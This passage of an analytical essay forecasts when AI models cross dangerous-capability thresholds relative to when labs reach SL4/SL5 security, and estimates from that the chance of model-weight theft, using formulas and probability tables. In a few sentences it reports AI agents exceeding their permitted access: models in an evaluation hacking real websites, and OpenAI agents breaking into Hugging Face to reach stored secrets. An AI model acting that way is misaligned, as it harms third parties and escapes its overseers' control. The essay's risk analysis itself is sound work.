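The capability date for Astra is no later than 7 August, when OpenAI first judged that the model might be Critical. It is probably somewhat earlier, since OpenAI had to train the model before testing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in mid-August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because the model might be Critical.

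Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. Anthropic's models can attack real targets. Mowshowitz notes that they had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, which led to three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

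The cyber threshold is a poor basis for calculating a gap, even though a model has crossed it, because OpenAI names no RAND security level for it and Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+.

### Has a model already automated AI research?

Of Anthropic's two tests for this threshold, the evidence is much stronger for doubled progress than for replacing the whole research staff.

*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, reports that Anthropic judged in August that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the overall pace. To test whether a model could fully replace its technical staff, Anthropic uses CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from its own research and engineering. It estimates that such a model would score at least 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known only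 as "Model 2" scored 62.8%.

If each model tried each problem once, chance could move a score by four or five points. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 may therefore be due to chance, but Model 2's lead is probably real. All three are well short of 85%, and because Anthropic says "at least", even a model that scored 85% might not be good enough. Anthropic was also less confident than in earlier reports, since its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements.

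The evaluation organisation METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published a second study the same day, on the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according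 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which adds that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret that evidence.

The little data that METR could publish is also consistent with the pace of progress having risen a lot but not doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds a good match if Anthropic made a one-off jump when it introduced the larger Mythos models and then progressed 1.63 times as fast as before.

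People work faster with the newest models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Research also needs computing power, and experiments take time to run however quickly someone writes the code.

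Replacing a lab's whole research staff looks further off. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. A lab's models may do better on its own work than on these tasks, but the results make it unlikely that any model could yet replace all of its researchers.

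So Anthropic may have had a model past the threshold since July, but only by the test of doubled progress.

### Why releases are a late signal

The capability date can fall weeks before the public learns that a model exists. By mid-July, Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but outsiders didn't learn of it until 14 August, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anyone tracking only releases would have missed it, although a thief could have stolen its weights at any time after training.

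Finding out what such a model can do can take even longer. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date it concerned. If those models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the gap would have existed for almost four months when METR published.

Estimates of how far internal models lead public ones depend on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. Using METR's graph, dprkay estimated that internal models lead by about three weeks. But Model 2 scored 12.5 points above Mythos 5 on CoBench, and Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal work. Its lead in research, which this threshold measures, may therefore be longer than a month.

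### From a time horizon to a date

The best-known trend in AI capability is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon. If β were 0.6, for example, it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks a tenth as long.

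Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target horizon. Suppose the target is one working month, or 167 hours:

- 167 ÷ 27 = 6.2, so the horizon has to grow about sixfold
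- log₂(6.2) = 2.63, the number of doublings needed
- 2.63 × 3.6 months = 9.5 months
- 20 November 2026 + 9.5 months = early September 2027

The next table repeats the calculation for longer targets and also uses the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) gave for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
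| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | End of September 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | End of September 2029 | June 2032 |

Errors in measuring the horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which moves the date by only 4.3 months at the faster growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible source of bias.

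The growth rate may not hold for longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier stretch could make later progress look easier than it will be. Results from METR's old and new task sets also should not be combined, because the new tasks are harder. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old set in February, and comparing that with the November figure of 27 hours on the new set would suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months.

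### Which horizon means automated research?

The choice of target affects the forecast date more than any of these errors does. Changing the target from a month to a year delays that date by almost 13 months even at the faster rate, and nobody knows which target corresponds to the threshold.

A short horizon might be enough to double the pace of progress. If METR's central estimate is right, models with horizons of about a day have already doubled it, because many AI agents can work at once while people choose the direction. Replacing every researcher could require a horizon of years, since the AI would have to decide what to study and notice months later if an idea was wrong.

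METR's tasks are also easier than a researcher's job in some ways. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that the people METR times know little about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new contractor could do in two hours and an experienced employee might finish much faster.

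*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates from this trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam estimated OpenAI's at about 12 minutes. If the horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than the trend implies, it would reach a given length about 18 months later. Naam thinks this factor is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

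An 80% horizon may exaggerate the difference, because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as written, and these count as failures. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. The difference looks smaller at lower success rates. In the November post that Naam used, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. At METR's growth rate, a tenfold difference amounts to about a year of progress.

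### What the forecasters expect

The most detailed recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

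They began with METR's estimate that progress had doubled and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). They then used several methods to get a date:

- Extending the recent growth in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
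- Extending how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's own simulation that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

These methods are not fully independent, because the group's view rests more on METR's report than on any other source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If progress has sped up by only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the AI-driven part is about 1.2 times. The simulation result is especially fragile. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from an unusual subset of runs in a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong.

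Other forecasts concern different events. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a goal, not a median forecast. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of top research teams | "Plausible, as soon as early 2027" |
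| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is closest to Anthropic's test of replacing its whole staff, although Anthropic compares AI with its own employees and adds a limit on cost. None of these events closely matches the test of doubled progress, which a lab could meet while still depending on its researchers. Anthropic's "early 2027" is the early end of the range it considers plausible, not its best guess. Much of the apparent 13-year disagreement between Erdil and the AI Futures Project disappears when we compare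 similar events, but a large difference remains. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass human experts before 2029, while the group puts the chance at 35–65% before 2028.

### How past forecasts have fared

AI models have mostly improved on tests faster than recent forecasts predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of the length of tasks that models could complete without writing out their reasoning. The forecasters expected this to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, at least three years early.

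A forecast can also look worse partway through than at the end. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with the middle 60% of outcomes between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the best public models were at 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though METR measured them on harder tasks.

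Forecasts of what AI does in real work have a different record. According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario implied time horizons, at an 80% success rate, more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that, on METR's estimate, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the same scenario. The scenario may have overestimated how reliably AI completes long tasks and underestimated how much a less reliable AI can speed up research. It would therefore be a mistake to correct every capability forecast in the same direction.

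### Fast, middle and slow distributions

The table gives the chance that Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold by each date, under either test as worded on 8 July 2026. A model that is only expected does not count. The percentages are judgements. They assume no industry-wide pause but allow for Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next model.

| By the end of | Fast | Middle | Slow |
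|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| June 2027 | 65% | 35% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| December 2028 | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| December 2030 | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| Median date | End of March 2027 | Mid-October 2027 | End of 2029 |

The **fast** scenario assumes METR's central estimate is right and the pace of progress has doubled, mainly because of AI. In that case, Anthropic may already have a model past the threshold, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether the faster pace will last.

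**Middle**, the best single choice of the three, gives more weight to the lower half of METR's range and to the possibility that a one-off jump explains part of the acceleration. Under it, Anthropic could meet the test of doubled progress during 2027, or replace its researchers around the dates given by the AI Futures Project's simpler methods.

The **Slow** scenario assumes that the recent acceleration came mostly from larger models and that AI improves at messy research as gradually as Naam argues. It gives a 40% chance that the threshold will still be uncrossed at the end of 2030. That is still earlier than Erdil's median date for full automation, because a lab can cross this threshold long before AI does every job.

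Amodei thinks the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, so a reasonable starting point for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is the same distributions shifted a few months later.

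## Calculating the chance and length of a gap

Companies treat two of the thresholds as already crossed. The size of the gap at those two is a question of present fact, but the answer depends on how much security each threshold requires.

| Standard applied | Known biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic) | Cyberattack (OpenAI's Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own rule | No gap under ASL-3 as now worded; possibly one since May 2025 under the wording of March 2025 | OpenAI states no level, so nobody can measure a gap |
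| SL2+, which Google DeepMind recommends | Probably no gap | Probably no gap |
| SL4 | A gap since the model crossed the threshold | A gap since August 2026 at the latest |

No company asks for SL4 at either threshold. But the bottom row is the relevant one for someone who worries mainly about foreign intelligence services, because Faisal reports that Anthropic calls states with new attack methods "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers have made no public commitments on security, so they have no rule to check.

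For automated research, both dates are still uncertain, so a forecaster can give only the chance of a gap.

### The formula

Let S be the time from today until the security date and C the time from today until the capability date. There is a gap if S is greater than C. If the two are independent, the calculation is simple:

chance of a gap = sum, over all future periods, of (chance that C falls in the period) × (chance that S falls later)

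There is a shortcut if both times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a reasonable shape for durations, since they can't be negative and a project is more likely to finish two years late than two years early. The difference between two bell curves is also a bell curve, and the chance that it is above zero is

P = Φ((ln mS − ln mC) ÷ √(σS² + σC² − 2ρσSσC))

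- P is the chance of a gap.
- mS and mC are the medians of S and C, counted from the same day.
- σS and σC measure how uncertain each time is. With σ = 0.5, the middle 80% of outcomes run from about half the median to almost twice the median. With σ = 0.8, they run from about a third of it to almost three times it.
- ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of S and C. It is 0 if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to be early or late together.
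- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ turns a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers. A lab plans to finish its security work in two years, and similar projects typically take 1.5 times as long as planned, so mS is 3 years. We assume that σS is 0.5, mC is 1.5 years, σC is 0.8 and ρ is zero. The top of the fraction is ln 3 − ln 1.5 = 0.69, and the bottom is √(0.25 + 0.64) = 0.94. Dividing gives 0.73, so the chance of a gap is Φ(0.73), or 77%.

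| Case | mS | mC | ρ | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0 | 77% |
| No uplift | 2 years | 1.5 years | 0 | 62% |
| One-year crash programme | 1 year | 1.5 years | 0 | 33% |
| Capability much further off | 3 years | 8 years | 0 | 15% |
| Dates that move together | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 | 84% |

The crash programme has a 33% chance of a gap only if its true median length is one year. If one year is just the planned length, and the work overruns as the other programmes did, the median is 1.5 years and the chance is 50%. For a 10% chance, the lab would need a median of about five months, less than half the time it expects to have before the capability arrives. The margin has to be this large because the capability could easily arrive much sooner than its median date.

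In the starting case, security usually arrives after the dangerous capability. A positive correlation between the two dates raises the chance of a gap because dates that move together are less likely to swap order. In the crash programme, where security usually arrives first, the same correlation lowers the chance from 33% to 28%.

ρ is hard to estimate. Better AI could help engineers finish the security work sooner, which would make ρ positive. But a lab whose models improve unexpectedly fast may move its security staff to urgent problems, as Anthropic did in 2026, and that would lower ρ. The estimates for SL4 and SL5 below use ρ = 0.

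### Estimates for SL4 and SL5

The shortcut assumes that both dates lie in the future, but Anthropic may already have a model past the automated-research threshold. The estimates use the longer sum instead, with Anthropic's fast, middle and slow capability distributions from earlier. They count from 1 January 2027. If a model has already crossed the threshold, they treat a gap as certain, because no lab is at SL4. They also assume that after 2030 the chance that the threshold remains uncrossed keeps shrinking at its 2028–2030 rate.

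No lab has published a schedule for SL4, so the planned lengths are judgements:

- **SL4, fast:** a 12-month crash programme that finishes on time.
- **SL4, middle:** a 24-month plan, multiplied by 1.32, the median ratio for public-sector IT.
- **SL4, slow:** a 36-month plan, multiplied by 1.6, the minimum ratio for issuing smart cards at the eight federal agencies.

The SL5 figures start from published targets. The fast case is 1.5 times the 12 months that Dean expects from a top-priority government effort. The other two cases start from the 2028–2029 target of Thiergart and colleagues, plus six months to activate SL5. The middle case is 1.32 times the period from their March 2026 draft to SL5 being in use by July 2029. The slow case is 1.6 times the period from the same draft to SL5 being in use by July 2030.

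In every case σS is 0.5. On the IT curves, the 80% ratio is about 1.5 times the median ratio, which corresponds to a σ of 0.47.

| Security case | Median security date | Chance of a gap, fast capability | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL4, fast | January 2028 | 81% | 58% | 22% |
| SL4, middle | August 2029 | 95% | 83% | 47% |
| SL4, slow | October 2031 | 99% | 93% | 66% |
| SL5, fast | July 2028 | 89% | 69% | 32% |
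| SL5, middle | July 2030 | 97% | 88% | 56% |
| SL5, slow | February 2033 | 99% | 95% | 73% |

With the middle case for both dates, the chance of a gap at SL4 is 83%. It falls below 50% only if AI progress is slow and the security work is not.

A lab can reduce the chance of a gap only so far by working faster. The middle distribution gives a 15% chance that Anthropic has such a model by the end of 2026, so even a perfect programme that started in January would leave at least a 15% chance of a gap. To bring the chance down even to 50%, the lab would need a median time to SL4 of about nine months.

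The fast case for SL5 deserves the least weight of the six. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies "at least several years away" from even a more minimal version of RAND's SL5 list, and some experts doubt that any system can meet the standard. A 10% chance that SL5 is impossible would raise the middle figure by only about one percentage point, because a gap is already so likely, but the gap would never close if SL5 is impossible.

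### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case for SL4 and changes one input at a time. Its last column gives the average time the lab would have the model without SL4, counting from January 2027 and treating outcomes with no gap as zero.

| Input changed | Chance of a gap | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 23 months |
| Slow capability distribution | 47% | 12 months |
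| Fast capability distribution | 95% | 30 months |
| 12-month plan instead of 24 | 66% | 9 months |
| 36-month plan instead of 24 | 90% | 40 months |
| Overrun ratio of 1.0 instead of 1.32 | 77% | 16 months |
| Overrun ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.32 | 86% | 30 months |
| Starting at SL2, with six more months of planned work | 87% | 31 months |

The capability date has the largest effect on whether there is a gap. Moving from the slow distribution to the fast one raises the chance of a gap by 48 percentage points, compared with 24 points for tripling the length of the plan and 9 for raising the overrun ratio from 1.0 to 1.6. So two forecasters who disagree about the chance of a gap at SL4 probably disagree about AI progress, and more research into IT overruns would do little to resolve their disagreement.

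The security work matters more for the length of the gap. A 12-month plan cuts the average exposure from 23 months to nine, although a gap remains more likely than not. This is a good reason for a lab to hurry even if it expects to be late.

### How long a gap lasts

The length of a gap, G, is S − C. When there is a gap, its average length is greater than the difference between the two medians. In the illustration, the medians are 1.5 years apart, but the average gap is 2.3 years. The average is greater because it excludes the outcomes in which security comes first, and because the worst overruns raise it.

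The average exposure in the table above is the sum, over all future months, of the chance that the lab has the model multiplied by the chance that it still lacks SL4. In the middle case for SL4, this is 23 months. Dividing by the 83% chance of a gap gives an average of 28 months when there is a gap. The same calculation for the middle case of SL5 gives an average exposure of 35 months, or 39 months when there is a gap.

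These lengths leave out any time before January 2027, so they are too short if Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in 2026.

### The chance of theft during a gap

If successful thefts happened independently and at a steady rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance of at least one theft during a gap of G years would be

1 − exp(−λG)

Here exp(−λG) is the chance that no theft happens in that time. Choosing λ is difficult because the evidence is poor and the sources count different events.

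**Known thefts.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none is publicly known from 2026. Counting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2026 gives about 12 lab-years without a known theft. If λ had been 0.25 per lab, the chance of seeing no thefts would have been only 5%, so 0.25 is a rough upper limit for those years. The limit doubles to 0.5 if half of all thefts stay secret. It also comes from a period when the models were much less worth stealing. These figures exclude leaks, of which RAND had already counted one or two by 2024.

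**Known attempts.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that states are seeking US AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting people hired remotely under false pretences. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. People who can carry out such thefts are also a threat to model weights, but we can't calculate a rate from these reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and reached hundreds of stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Fourteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had taken any OpenAI weights.

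**Forecasts.** In December 2024, six people forecasting for Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave a median probability of 65% that someone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030. That implies a λ of about 0.21 a year for all the labs together. It would be lower for any one lab, and lower still for theft alone.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, a play-money market, gives a much higher figure. It resolves yes if any of four companies discloses a theft of its model weights before 2027, and it stood at 41% in May 2026. With seven months left, 41% implies a λ of 0.9. One trader put the chance at 18%, partly because none of the year's incidents had involved weights. That implies a λ of 0.34. No such disclosure was publicly known by early December, so the trader's figure looks closer.

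The poll behind Dean's forecast supports no particular rate, because agreement among respondents is not a probability.

Dean's standard of a 5% risk per two-month attempt provides another check. If attackers of the matching class tried six times a year, a lab that exactly met the standard would have a 26% chance of losing its weights each year, which corresponds to a λ of 0.31. A lab in a gap is below the standard, so each attempt would have more than a 5% chance of succeeding.

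A plausible range for one lab is therefore wide. The table uses 0.1, 0.3 and 1 theft per year.

| Length of gap | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 12 months | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 28 months | 21% | 50% | 90% |

Putting an average gap length into the formula overstates the chance of theft when the length is uncertain, because a theft has often happened already by the later months of a long gap. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the gap is equally likely to last four months or 52 months. The chance of theft is 10% for the short gap and 73% for the long one, an average of 41%, but the table gives 50% for the average length of 28 months. The middle case of SL4 has an 83% chance of a gap, so the overall chance of theft during a gap is at most about 42% (83% of 50%) when λ is 0.3.

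λ probably won't stay constant either. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because the lab would tighten its security afterwards, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many. A patient state with one good route into a lab would save it for a model worth having. If so, the quiet years before the threshold say little about the risk after it.

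The number of capable attackers may also be growing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual criminals using AI to run multi-victim campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. But λ should fall during a gap if the lab finishes its best controls early, before it reaches SL4.

### Does theft matter if rivals soon catch up?

A thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally good one will soon be free to download. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues similarly that restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos model achieves little because models with public weights have caught up. Banerjee adds that a thief would struggle to make money by selling access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. A thief would also learn little from the weights about how to train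 the next model, unless the lab had trained the stolen model on its internal documents.

How long open models take to catch up depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. In May, Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January. Public tests may understate the lag, however. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

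In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models lag the frontier in cyberattack by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a similar lag for a newer open model.

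These figures also measure only the lags between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a group still needs time to switch to a new model, and more time to carry out an attack with it. A thief must do some of the same work after stealing a model.

#### What a short lag changes

If everyone can download an equivalent model six months after the lab first has it, a thief gains nothing by stealing the lab's model after that. With λ at 0.3, the chance that someone steals the model within those six months is 14%, whether the gap lasts one year or three.

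But the lab keeps training new models, and the newest is always about six months ahead of what anyone can download. A thief who steals it in the last month of a 28-month gap still gets a six-month head start. The chance of a worthwhile theft is therefore still 50%, though the short lag limits the advantage from each theft.

Theft still matters at the weapons and cyber thresholds, despite that limit. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about AI that might try to take over. It says closed models are about six months ahead, so if they are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed AIs will have that long to warn people, prepare and plan. An early theft shortens that time. Once a comparable open model is released, SL4 on the older closed model protects very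 little.

#### Why months may count for more in automated research

Rivals keep up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies say Chinese companies do this to leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. If that is right, the lag is short partly because rivals can query the best models. If labs blocked distillation, the lag would grow and rivals would gain more from stealing weights.

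Outsiders cannot distil a model that only a lab's staff can use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that these internal models are the real risk. Anthropic had one in July 2026 that it did not plan to release, and a lab may also have good reason to keep its best automated researcher to itself. A rival would then have to steal the model or build an equivalent without access to the original.

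Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. In six months, the lab that has it makes 30 months of progress at the ordinary rate, while a rival without it makes six and falls another 24 months behind. If the rival steals the model on the first day and can use it equally well, it falls no further behind. Even if the model only doubled the speed of research, which is closer to METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the theft would save the rival from falling another six months of ordinary progress behind over the same period.

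That is the most favourable case for the thief. A rival with fewer chips would run fewer copies and fewer experiments, so it would get only part of the speed-up. There is also little sign so far that faster research has helped the leaders extend their lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, and the best open model was only about three months behind in December 2026. But those comparisons cover released models, which rivals can distil, so they are weak evidence of how far behind a rival would be if the leading lab kept its best model private.

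## Why the past may mislead in either direction

The forecast so far assumes that a lab's security programme will overrun about as much as past programmes did. But in those programmes, both defenders and attackers wrote their code by hand. The defenders also had little control over when the danger would arrive, whereas a lab decides when to train its next model.

| Difference from past programmes | What it changes | Likely effect |
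|---|---|---|
| AI writes code and finds flaws | Security date | Earlier, but buildings, chips and vetting limit the gain |
| Labs are rich and young, and are building new data centres | Security date | Earlier |
| A government may step in | Both dates | Security earlier, or capability later |
| Strict isolation slows research | Security date | Later, because labs put it off |
| Labs keep growing during the work | Security date | Later |
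| AI helps attackers | Security date and required level | Later and higher |
| Labs can slow their own progress | Capability date | Later |

### How much of the work AI can shorten

Much of the work for SL4 is software. Engineers have to find every route to the weights, rewrite the tools that use them and remove the exceptions. AI is good at this kind of work, and Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The best data on IT overruns come from projects that finished by 2014, so they may overstate how far this part of a lab's plan will overrun. A lab also has its strongest model before outsiders do, and can use it to look for flaws in its own systems.

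However, AI may find flaws faster than engineers can test and install the repairs, because the code at a leading lab can, according to Nevo, run to billions of lines. A lab can repair its own code without waiting for anyone, but it also depends on a great deal of outside software.

Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Defenders have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and install it on critical systems, while an attacker can try it immediately on existing flaws. A lab could have AI write replacements for its riskiest third-party programs, but fewer people will have used the new code and found its flaws.

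The physical work sets a firmer limit. In the invented SL5 schedule above, the lab needed 33 months for chips, 26 for a building and 15 for staff, in parallel, and then six months to install and test everything. Suppose AI halves both the 18 months of chip design and the final six months. The chips are then ready after 24 months and the building after 26, so the lab finishes after 29 months instead of 39. Speeding up chip design further would save no more time, because the building would still take 26 months.

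SL4 involves less construction, so AI could help more. A 24-month plan might be half software work and half work that can only start once the software is done. If AI makes the software work three times as fast, the plan shrinks to 16 months. This is a substantial gain, but 12 of those months are work that AI has not shortened.

### Rich, young companies

Labs can pay for more staff and equipment than most government agencies could, and they have fewer old systems to preserve. They are also building data centres, so they can include shielding and secure rooms from the start. A lab that designs a site for SL5 in 2027 avoids the cost of rebuilding it in 2029.

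A good test of whether this makes labs faster has just begun. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies were bringing forward the move of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They had expected the move to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems.

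While testing unreleased models, the companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The statement also makes clear that the US government's warning three days earlier referred to these weaknesses, not to Anthropic's separate research on the new standards.

The companies have 207 days from the statement to the end of June. If they overrun by the median ratio for public-sector IT, 1.32, they will finish in early September 2027. If they overrun by as much as the eight agencies did in issuing smart cards, they will finish in November at the earliest. Finishing on time would be good evidence that labs can beat the historical record, at least on work that needs no new buildings and already has standards. So far the labs have only a plan, and they will judge for themselves whether they have met it.

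Youth is also a disadvantage, because a young company keeps changing while its engineers try to secure it. Anthropic widened its hardening goal in October partly because it was running more software on its own machines, without a cloud supplier's software in between. This gives Anthropic more control but also leaves it with security work that the supplier used to do.

The effect on the schedule is easy to underestimate. Let P be the planned length of the work and r the amount of new work that appears for each month the lab spends on it. The lab finishes after

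P ÷ (1 − r)

If a 24-month plan gains two months of new work a year, r is 1/6 and the lab finishes after about 29 months. With four months of new work a year it needs 36 months, and with six it needs 48. If new work appears as fast as the lab completes old work, the lab never finishes.

The organisations behind past projects grew too, so their overrun ratios already include some of the delay that growth causes. Multiplying a plan by 1.32 and then adding the full allowance for growth would count part of that delay twice. The extra allowance should cover only the amount by which a lab grows faster than those organisations did.

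### What an emergency effort could change

A government has things that a lab cannot buy, such as classified warnings, staff with clearances and secure sites. It can also organise tests that no private company could. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and the military test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unreported flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls for the state to help secure the labs, and notes that a commission advising Congress has recommended a "Manhattan Project".

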